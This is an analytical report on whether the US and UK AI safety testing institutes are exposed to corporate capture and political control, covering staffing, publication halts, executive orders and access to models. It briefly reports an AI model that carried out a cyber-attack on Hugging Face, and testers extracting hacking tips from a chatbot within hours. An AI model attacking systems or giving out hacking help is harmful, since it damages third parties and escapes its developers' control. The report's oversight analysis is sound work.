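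The other case is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems weren't told this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Outsiders couldn't rule out that OpenAI had trained on the answers, which made the score harder to trust, although having access doesn't prove that it did.

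The same paper cites research in which third-party evaluations often produced substantially lower scores than developers reported. Those evaluations tested general ability, where a company wants its model to do well, but the company would usually prefer a low score on a test of whether the model can help make a weapon. An institute that relied on company figures should therefore expect them to overstate how useful the model is and understate how dangerous it is.

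Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had seen milder versions of this in policy debates. One described companies "stonewalling or slow-walking" official requests. Another, a former congressional staffer, said companies prefer to argue about technical details because they have most of the statistics. An institute with its own scientists can argue back better than a congressional office, but it still can't tell how a company trained a model unless the company explains.

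### Staff who come from the companies and may return

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working at a company that develops them. Paul Christiano, whom the US institute appointed as head of AI safety in April 2024, had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on making models behave as their developers intend. He had also founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, as FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* (2024) reported. Collin Burns, whom the White House removed as CAISI's director in April 2026 after four days, had been a researcher at Anthropic.

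The government expects such people to leave again. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology official, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that he acknowledged they could easily earn more in the private sector. A tester on a two-year posting may not want to antagonize the company most likely to hire her next.

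Owning shares could also cause a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies that develop it. In mid-2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a former employee who still held shares could have lost a lot of money because of a harsh government report.

The best statistical evidence that job prospects can influence officials' decisions comes from outside AI. In a 2018 study that Wei and colleagues cite, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Nobody has published a similar comparison for AI testers, and there may be too few testers for one to be informative.

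Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether staff moving between government and industry was already a problem. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Another interviewee compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

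Excluding people with company connections would probably do more harm than good. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says a blanket ban on evaluators with past ties to developers would likely be impractical and undesirable. A former employee may know which safeguards her colleagues considered weak. If she left because she thought the company was careless, she could be stricter than someone who had never worked there. No public evidence shows that former employees at CAISI or UK AISI have been lenient towards the companies they left.

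### A shared outlook

Officials may favour an industry without expecting anything in return. They may admire the people who run it, meet few others who understand the subject, and gradually adopt the companies' view of which problems are serious. Researchers call this cultural capture.

The influence of status came up in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews. According to one interviewee, some executives dismissed critics outside the industry as "old" and promoted the idea that the engineers who build AI understand it best and aren't worried. But no interviewee thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some scholars believe financial regulators identified with banks before the 2008 crisis.

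In June 2025, the US commerce secretary renamed the institute CAISI and changed its stated purpose. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, notes that CAISI became "industry's primary point of contact" in the government and was also told to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Oduro works at Data & Society, a research organisation that studies technology's social effects. She contrasts this mission with the original one, which involved academics and civil society as well as companies.

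The change gives the centre two conflicting jobs, though it doesn't by itself show that companies captured it. The same staff must defend American companies from foreign regulators and look for dangers in those companies' products. Any danger they find will also give the foreign regulators an argument for regulating those companies.

Oduro's account suggests that the outlook had narrowed even before the change of government. At a workshop in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security. She had asked, without success, for every group's work to include issues such as discrimination. Companies may have wanted this narrower focus, but so did many safety researchers with no commercial reason to. A public body can come to share an industry's priorities because the same small community of experts advises both.

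### A say over what is tested and published

Companies can influence what an institute tests by publishing their own ideas first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in 2023, set out which dangerous abilities the company would look for in its models and what it would do about them. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought such announcements effectively set the agenda for regulation. The institutes' main subjects, such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, overlap heavily with the companies' lists.

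This overlap is hard to interpret because the dangers are serious, and an institute would be foolish to ignore them just to prove its independence. A better test of independence is whether the institute also studies risks that the companies would rather not discuss, and whether it sets its own thresholds for concern. If a company decides both which ability to measure and what score counts as dangerous, the institute is mostly checking that the company calculated the score correctly.

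Companies can also ask for changes to a draft report, sometimes for good security reasons. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators may face limits on what they report even when a company has invited them and isn't paying them. A company can refuse access to an evaluator who won't accept those limits, so the limits may be settled before testing begins.

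Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. The critics in the Associated Press's report feared deference to the technology industry as well as political pressure.

None of this shows that a company asked for the silence. Silence helps a company with an embarrassing result, but it deprives a company with a good result of the government's endorsement. The question is harder to investigate without the missing agreements, which might have shown what the companies could ask CAISI to remove.

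### Documented influence since 2025

The largest recent attempt to catalogue company influence is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin. It identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture and finds 249 cases of them in 100 news articles. The articles date from around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

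This is strong evidence that companies try to influence AI policy, and that journalists often notice. It can't show how often they succeed, because the researchers chose articles from periods of intense lobbying, and a case can fit a pattern without having changed a decision. The study also covers AI policy in general and doesn't focus on the institutes.

The public record up to late 2026 shows that the institutes are exposed to capture, but it contains no confirmed case of a company getting CAISI or UK AISI to drop a test or soften a finding against the evidence. Most of the relevant documents are confidential, though.

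According to Transformer, the reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Both institutes depend on these companies for voluntary access, so that dependence can't explain the difference by itself. The difference could be a sign of capture, if CAISI went easy on American companies, but UK AISI also has far more money and staff. CAISI may also have reported flaws privately, or the companies may have left its findings out.

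### Do safety rules favour large companies?

One worry is that companies will make their testers too lenient. Some critics worry more that large companies will welcome strict oversight because smaller rivals can't afford it.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf develops this concern in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), an article in the journal *AI & Society*. He defines capture as the use of regulation by organisations with economic or political power to enrich themselves unjustly. He argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because the subject is so technical that officials need the companies' help, the stakes are high enough to justify strict rules, and a few firms hold most of the power. Captured rules could keep out small developers and leave the public with less choice. Metcalf also finds problems with several proposed remedies.

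The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, explains how companies might gain this influence without a conspiracy. It uses the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol when the shops were shut. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and large developers to the bootleggers. Even if the advocates are sincere, the resulting rules could burden a start-up more than a company with hundreds of lawyers.

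An institute without regulatory powers can't impose these costs directly, so the worry is stronger for a future licensing body than for today's institutes. But an institute could still design tests that later become legal requirements. If a proper evaluation takes several weeks of help from a company's engineers, Google can provide that help much more easily than a firm with ten employees.

There is also evidence that companies have pushed for weaker regulation. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared that regulation would be weak. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use evaluation frameworks, alignment techniques and other safety measures to influence the law in their favour. A company can cite these measures when it argues that further rules are unnecessary. Araujo and colleagues describe a concern that voluntary cooperation with an institute may make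 governments less willing to regulate effectively.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company may oppose a costly rule while it has a chance of stopping it, then try to shape the rule once it looks inevitable. R Street's own description of the market is some evidence against its fears. It reports strong competition, new entrants and prices about 80 per cent lower than in 2023 after adjusting for quality, so any attempt by large developers to shut out rivals through safety rules has had little success.

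R Street prefers private oversight, in which competing certifiers would lose business if their assessments proved unreliable, and cites credit-rating agencies as an example. Those agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and the banks that issued the securities had paid for the ratings. Competition can encourage leniency when the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor.

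### What cooperation has achieved

The case for working closely with companies is that it produces results. Araujo and colleagues attribute the British and American institutes' access to models before release to their good relations with industry. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Companies' own published reports also include vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in later models. Companies would have little reason to publicise such findings if they had captured the institutes.

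This shows that cooperation can work when a problem is easy to fix. Both sides want to remove a security flaw, and fixing it makes the company look responsible. Cooperation is harder when an institute finds a problem that could delay a major release for months. The public doesn't know how often that has happened or what either institute did.

OpenAI has also asked the government to expand CAISI. In June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to ask Congress for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department. The company wanted the department to hire more scientists with expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. On the same visit, Altman argued against requiring government approval before models are released, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Reuters added that OpenAI was preparing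 to sell shares to the public, and that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed new releases.

Self-interest explains the June proposal well. A respected government tester that couldn't block a release would reassure customers and investors while placing little burden on OpenAI. The proposed funding might still be well spent. Kratsios told Congress that CAISI could benefit from more resources, and senior members of both parties on the House science committee supported increasing its budget. The money would come from taxpayers, so it would not make the centre financially dependent on OpenAI.

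OpenAI's position had changed by September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company now wanted mandatory rules, including independent assessment and required pre-release evaluations. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a top executive had also endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party reviews. These reports make it hard to argue that OpenAI supported testing only to avoid binding rules.

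The September position could still be self-interested. OpenAI had disclosed in July that one of its models had carried out a cyber-attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, and new rules may have started to look likely. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors would have to match it. OpenAI's executives may also have been alarmed by the attack. People often support a policy for both public-spirited and selfish reasons, and outsiders can rarely separate the two.

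The June request seems better explained by self-interest than by public spirit, but it is weak evidence of whether CAISI is captured, because a company could want the centre to grow whether it expected fair tests or lenient ones. OpenAI's position on giving CAISI a legal right to test the company's models and publish the results would be stronger evidence, because supporting that right would mean giving up its power to punish a report it disliked.

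## How has political control reached the US centre?

Companies decide whether CAISI can test their models, but the president and the commerce secretary control almost everything else about it. Since June 2025 the Trump administration has renamed the centre twice, replaced one director within days, gone months without appointing a permanent one, and reportedly ordered it to stop publishing its assessments. Named officials have confirmed some of these events, but the only evidence for others comes from anonymous sources in news reports.

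### A new name and mission

The Biden administration created the institute by executive decision, so a later administration could change its duties without asking Congress. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but he kept the institute.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US centre CAISI that June. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation while ensuring that commercial AI systems met national security standards. Critics such as Oduro thought the new mission favoured industry.

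A new government is entitled to choose a different mission, and the centre kept publishing under the new one. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, cites two of its reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one from September 2025 and one from May 2026. Both reports suited the new mission because they examined a foreign rival. But the centre also found security flaws that OpenAI fixed in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, so it was still looking for problems in American products.

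In 2025 Lutnick described national security as a pretext for restricting AI companies, but by June 2026 the administration was citing it as a reason for tighter control over their models. In the meantime, Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could carry out cyber-attacks, had given officials a new reason to worry.

### Two directors in three months

The Washington Post reported that Collin Burns started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Unnamed sources told the Post that officials were concerned about his past work at Anthropic, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The trade publication MeriTalk summarises the Post as reporting that the White House acted once it realised he had worked there.

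The Commerce Department described the same week differently. Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall for the job. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The site first reported that Burns would leave CAISI but later corrected this.

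A director could easily still be onboarding in his first week, so the accounts conflict mainly over who decided to remove Burns and why. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Some officials thought this feud led to Burns's removal, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a June Wall Street Journal article. White House intervention seems more likely than a routine change of plan, because departments rarely replace a director within days of choosing him, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources.

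One reasonable argument against appointing Burns was that he would have supervised tests of Anthropic, his recent employer. Keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic would have been an ordinary solution, but no official has said publicly whether anyone considered it. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, came from OpenAI and kept his post, although he had left that company years earlier and held a less senior position.

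Fall was a more conventional choice. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists posts at the Office of Naval Research, the Department of Energy and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. In Trump's first term he ran the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure on 20 July.

A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary, and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. But in April a department spokesman had called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and the statement Mitchell quotes doesn't mention a temporary term. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) notes that the department gave no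 reason for the resignation. Fall may have privately agreed to a short stay, or officials may have described it that way afterwards.

Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST, a job he had held only since 30 June. The department told Axios that it expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks. Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, AP reported that the centre still had none.

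No public evidence suggests that anyone kept the post vacant on purpose. A vacancy still weakens the centre, because an acting director with a much larger organisation to run has less time to argue with the White House. Any candidate for the permanent job will also know what happened to Burns.

### Testing agreements and the order of 2 June

According to the Journal's sources, White House officials told CAISI in May 2026 to take down its web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, while the administration was still preparing an executive order on AI. The White House may not have wanted CAISI to advertise a role that the order could give to someone else.

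Removing the page does not seem to have ended the agreements. In July, Financial Express still listed all three companies among those working with the centre. But outsiders lost a public record of who had agreed to what.

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Budd's letter describes its main provisions:

- The treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified process for measuring how capable advanced models are at cyber-attacks and related tasks.
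- Those agencies set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
- The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides when the government may share the assessments with developers and researchers.

None of the three lead agencies is part of the Commerce Department. A national security memo that the White House published the same week also mentioned security officials, but not CAISI, in a section on AI threats. According to the Journal's sources, the order was a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Some other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

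The order left the centre with some testing work. Transformer cites two sources who said the centre was continuing its tests and research, and a report that it would have a "crucial" role in the administration's planned voluntary standards.

### The halt to publication

The Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the new order. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying only that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

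Later events support the report. Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped releasing its assessments, and AP found in November that it had stopped publishing its research. So it is well established that publication stopped. Nothing public contradicts the claim that Cairncross helped to stop it, but the evidence for that claim is weaker.

The reason officials gave implied that the halt would be temporary. Five months later it was still in force, and the administration had not announced when it would end. Implementing an order that involves several agencies can take that long, but the explanation becomes less convincing as the months pass, especially for tests unrelated to cyber-attacks. CAISI also studies biological and chemical weapons, whereas the classified process Budd describes covers only cyber capability.

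On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, asking them to let the centre continue its work alongside other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible". His letter is useful evidence because he supported most of the administration's actions. He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology.

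His argument for publication was mainly about competition with China. The centre's reports had warned American businesses about weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and researchers outside government could build on the published methods. He didn't accuse anyone of suppressing a bad result.

The DeepSeek reports also make it less likely that the halt was meant only to protect American companies from embarrassment, because officials could have done that and still published criticism of Chinese models. OpenAI was asking officials to preserve CAISI's power, so the halt does not look like a simple favour to the largest developers. OpenAI might still have welcomed a strong centre that published less, but there is no public evidence that it asked for one.

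Rivalry between officials is another possible explanation. The Journal's sources said some people in the administration saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. An official could sincerely want to keep sensitive results secret and also want his own office to control them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, worried that excessive testing by any agency could slow the release of new products.

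The public evidence best supports a combination of security concerns and a struggle over control. Whatever the motive, readers outside government could no longer see what the centre found.

### A small part in the Anthropic decision

When the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, its staff at CAISI could judge how dangerous the models were. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall had been briefed on its technical capabilities. Yet this work appears to have had little influence on the decision.

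Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Sacks, business leaders and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Lutnick seems to have mattered less, although his department formally imposed the controls. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to work with the company on reopening access. Much of this comes from accounts of private discussions, and people who give such accounts often exaggerate their own importance.

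The administration's reason for the controls is also uncertain. Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, says the department imposed them temporarily after a dispute involving the Pentagon over Anthropic's models. If the dispute was the main reason, a more influential testing centre might not have changed the outcome. But if officials were mainly worried about cyber-attacks, they ignored some of the best evidence available.

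Neither possibility is political interference with CAISI's findings, since a president may disregard technical advice, just as ministers may reject a scientific committee's recommendation. The harm is that the centre's work can be competent and still make no difference. That makes good staff harder to keep and gives the centre's leaders a reason to want a place closer to the decision-makers.

### Towards the White House

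Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, and his officials followed. By the end of that month, NIST had retitled a 2017 web page about its AI work *Super intelligence*. CAISI took its current name at about the same time. The White House calls the term the president's preference, and nobody has shown that the second renaming affected a test, but it suggests how quickly a technical agency adopts the president's language.

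On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

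The Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day work period that ends on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The council will assess risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks, AI with both civilian and military uses, and whether people can control the models and hold someone accountable for them.

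These subjects overlap heavily with CAISI's. The advisers could use CAISI's results, but the Force has asked a separate group to write the study. Michael will also build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December the Force met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord and agreed dates for steps such as hiring auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

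On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A summary carried by CNA attributes the plan to an unnamed White House official and doesn't identify the three. A senior Commerce official added that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

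This invitation, if Lutnick made it, would date from about April, the month Burns was removed and two months before the order to stop publishing. Lutnick would then have agreed to share control of the centre before the White House visibly took it, so the events of the summer would look less like a takeover against his wishes. The claim comes from one unnamed official in a department with good reason to deny that it was overruled.

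In November, two unnamed former officials described an informal reporting arrangement to AP. It may have been this plan in operation or a looser substitute for it. An informal arrangement could be harder to investigate because it may leave no written order showing who can give instructions to whom. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

Around the start of November, Cairncross's office also declined to release key records on the voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office may have valid legal grounds for withholding the records. But if CAISI's managers work for this office, outsiders may find it as hard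 to get records of the managers' instructions.

### The case for closer control

Some findings about AI models should be secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computer systems could help criminals use that model or build a similar one, and could show foreign governments which weaknesses American agencies know about. The NSA is better equipped than a small standards office to judge these dangers. UK AISI also withholds its full results.

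This argument supports removing details from a report more strongly than it supports publishing nothing. The centre could usually reveal that it had tested a model, how long it had spent, and whether the company had fixed the problems it found. It had published assessments for months before the halt, and officials have not publicly identified any that caused harm. If some had, the administration might not be able to say so without drawing attention to the information. Outsiders should be cautious for that reason, but the possibility can't justify an indefinite halt by itself.

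The administration can also argue that voters elected Trump to run the executive branch. CAISI is a small office inside a department whose secretary answers to him, and no law protects its director or guarantees its independence. An official who disagrees with the president about AI policy has no democratic right to overrule him, and an elected government will often have to weigh a test result against jobs, military needs and relations with other countries.

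These are good reasons for politicians to decide what to do about a finding, but not for them to decide what the finding is or to keep it from the public. Voters can judge the president's decision on a dangerous model more fairly if they know what his testers told him.

The argument that closeness brings influence is harder to answer. Nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to follow CAISI's advice, so that advice matters only if powerful people listen. The Anthropic decision showed what can happen when the testers are far from the discussion. Someone who reports directly to Kratsios and Cairncross has a better chance of explaining, before a decision, what a test did and did not show. The White House official who complained to The Information about poor coordination with Commerce made a version of this argument.

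AP reports that some people expect this closeness to bring the centre prominence and perhaps funding. Kratsios had already told Congress that CAISI could use more resources, and a science adviser who also manages the centre would have more reason to press for them. By November, though, the centre's regular funding was still $10 million a year.

Statements by the task force's leaders favour a strong government tester. Kupor argued on 12 October that officials should not simply wait for companies to report on their own safety work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while the government could still check compliance. The government would need people with CAISI's skills to carry out those checks.

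Critics doubt that the benefits of such influence would outweigh the harms. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told AP that the choice of Clayton and Michael framed model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He worried that consumer protection, privacy and civil rights would get less attention. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to shape the policy.

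Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, is also one of the two people to whom its senior staff would report. They might get more of his attention but find it harder to disagree with him. Companies could also become more guarded. The Journal cited analysts who thought developers might change their release plans if they feared that security officials would delay a model. A developer with that fear has less reason to volunteer its model's worst results.

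A centre that depends on one administration's favour may also lose its influence when that administration leaves. CAISI has already survived one change in the president's party, which Lewis found dangerous for agencies in general. Its closeness to Trump's White House in 2026 could count against it if the president who takes office in 2029 sees it as part of that White House.

An institute can work closely with political leaders and still publish. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes some of its work. CAISI's leaders could brief the president before anyone else and release a shorter report afterwards. The administration could therefore end the halt to publication and still get what it hopes to gain from moving them nearer to the White House.

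### Which findings changed, and who hears them

| Event | Confirmed or openly visible | Depends on unnamed sources | Known effect on findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First renaming, June 2025 | Lutnick's new name and mission | Nothing central | None; the centre kept publishing |
| Burns's replacement, April 2026 | Commerce chose Fall instead | The White House removed Burns over Anthropic | None |
| Agreements taken off the website, May | The page disappeared | White House officials ordered it | Hid the terms of testing, but no result |
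| Executive order, 2 June | Three other agencies lead on cyber tests | Officials' rivalry over the order | NSA director controls who sees those assessments |
| Halt to publication, June | The centre's reports stopped appearing | Cairncross and others ordered it | Hid whatever the centre has found since |
| Export controls, June | Commerce imposed them | Who pressed for them, and CAISI's small part | Officials apparently gave the findings little weight |
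| Fall's resignation, July | He left, and Raman took over | The post was always temporary | None |
| Reporting to the White House, October and November | Little | The planned move and the informal reporting | The White House may hear results first |

No public evidence shows that anyone changed a CAISI finding. Only the halt to publication clearly hid findings from the public. It meets part of the definition of political interference, since it was a publication order that changed what the centre could say. It would be much more serious if officials had issued it because of a particular result. A general rule that applies to every model and is made before anyone knows the results is closer to ordinary secrecy policy.

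To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know which assessments were nearly finished at the start of June and who had read them. If a draft contained bad news about an important American model, the timing would look suspicious. If the centre had nothing ready, or only another report on DeepSeek, the security explanation would be more believable. Congress could ask for a list of the drafts without their contents, which would avoid most of the secrecy problem.

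The changes in reporting lines matter more while findings are not public. Before June, a reader could compare CAISI's report on a model with what officials said about it. Now the White House could receive an accurate warning and describe it as reassuring, or ask for a milder version, and outsiders would have no published report to check. Staff who objected would be objecting to the people who control their careers.

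The public may still learn some of what the centre has found since June through the council's study, if the advisers use CAISI's tests and the White House releases the study in full. Sacks, who warned that excessive testing could slow the industry, now sits on the president's technology advisory council, according to AP. It would therefore help if the study also explained where the advisers disagreed with the testers.

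## Why has the UK institute fared differently, and how secure is it?

UK AISI has no stronger legal basis than CAISI, but it has grown and still publishes research, while CAISI has stopped publishing and come under closer White House control.

Rishi Sunak created UK AISI as Conservative prime minister. Labour kept it after winning the general election of July 2024, and Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has made it more prominent. UK AISI therefore survived the kind of change in governing party that Lewis found dangerous for American agencies, and it received more money.

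### What the institute has that CAISI lacks

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. It adds that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, presumably for several years. CAISI's regular funding is about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

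The money pays for specialists whom a government office would normally struggle to hire. UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile reprinted in The Indian Express. One team had recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Its leader, Xander Davies, said companies try to fix such problems and then report back.

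This work has made the AI Security Institute useful to the companies it tests, which cite its findings in their own reports on new models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos. It published its findings six days after the company announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The institute says it has tested more than 30 advanced models and that developers cooperate because its evaluations are rigorous. Developers also get free help from people who are good at breaking their safeguards.

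The institute also has powerful allies inside government. Transformer reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director.

These advantages explain the quality of the institute's work better than its freedom to publish. Even with more money, CAISI would have had to obey an order to stop. British ministers have wanted their institute to be visible, which is probably the more important difference. Britain's only major AI developer is the American-owned Google DeepMind, so a harsh report seldom embarrasses a national champion. The institute also gives ministers something to offer in international talks. American officials have a harder choice, because the president wants the companies CAISI tests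 to beat China.

### No statute and no distance from ministers

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no board with legal powers of its own, and ministers can rename it, move it or change what it works on without a vote in Parliament. The departments above it have also been changing. The government published a speech given by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in October 2026 under the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

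*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assesses six arrangements for governing AI, including the institute. It rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on the same six questions.

| Question | Rating for UK AISI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can the public accept the reasons for its decisions? | Strained | Ministers created it without legislation and later narrowed its scope |
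| Accountability: must anyone explain themselves and face consequences? | Adequate | It publishes reports and tools, and Parliament examines its work |
| Corrigibility: can an outsider correct or halt the AI system? | Failing | It cannot demand changes to a model or block a release |
| Non-domination: can affected people challenge decisions? | Strained | Companies can withdraw cooperation, and the institute has no recourse |
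| Subsidiarity: does authority sit at the right level? | Adequate | It shares methods and software with other countries |
| Resilience: would the arrangement survive a shock? | Strained | Nothing would replace it if it lost political support |

Rost made these judgements alone, using a framework he developed, and he asks other analysts to check them. The "failing" grade looks too harsh beside his other ratings. He rates the companies' voluntary commitments one step higher on corrigibility because companies can correct their own models. But UK AISI tests those same companies, and outside testing doesn't stop them from doing so. The grade is better read as a criticism of a system without enforcement powers than as a finding that the institute does its job badly.

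His point about dependence is stronger. He notes that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access. A few months later, the institute lost access to an important model.

### When Washington asked companies to wait

In September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that his staff had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to certain American organisations. Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, was reportedly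 also among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing.

A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. American officials said they wanted to protect American systems before sharing the models with partners. One of them told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early access to Mythos in April, unless American testers had already finished with it.

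How much access the institute lost is uncertain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model, but the other accounts name only Mythos 5.1. De Zoete said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This followed work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The announcement did not name every model, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan said he was confident about testing the latest generation, but added that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about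 the permanence of any outcome".

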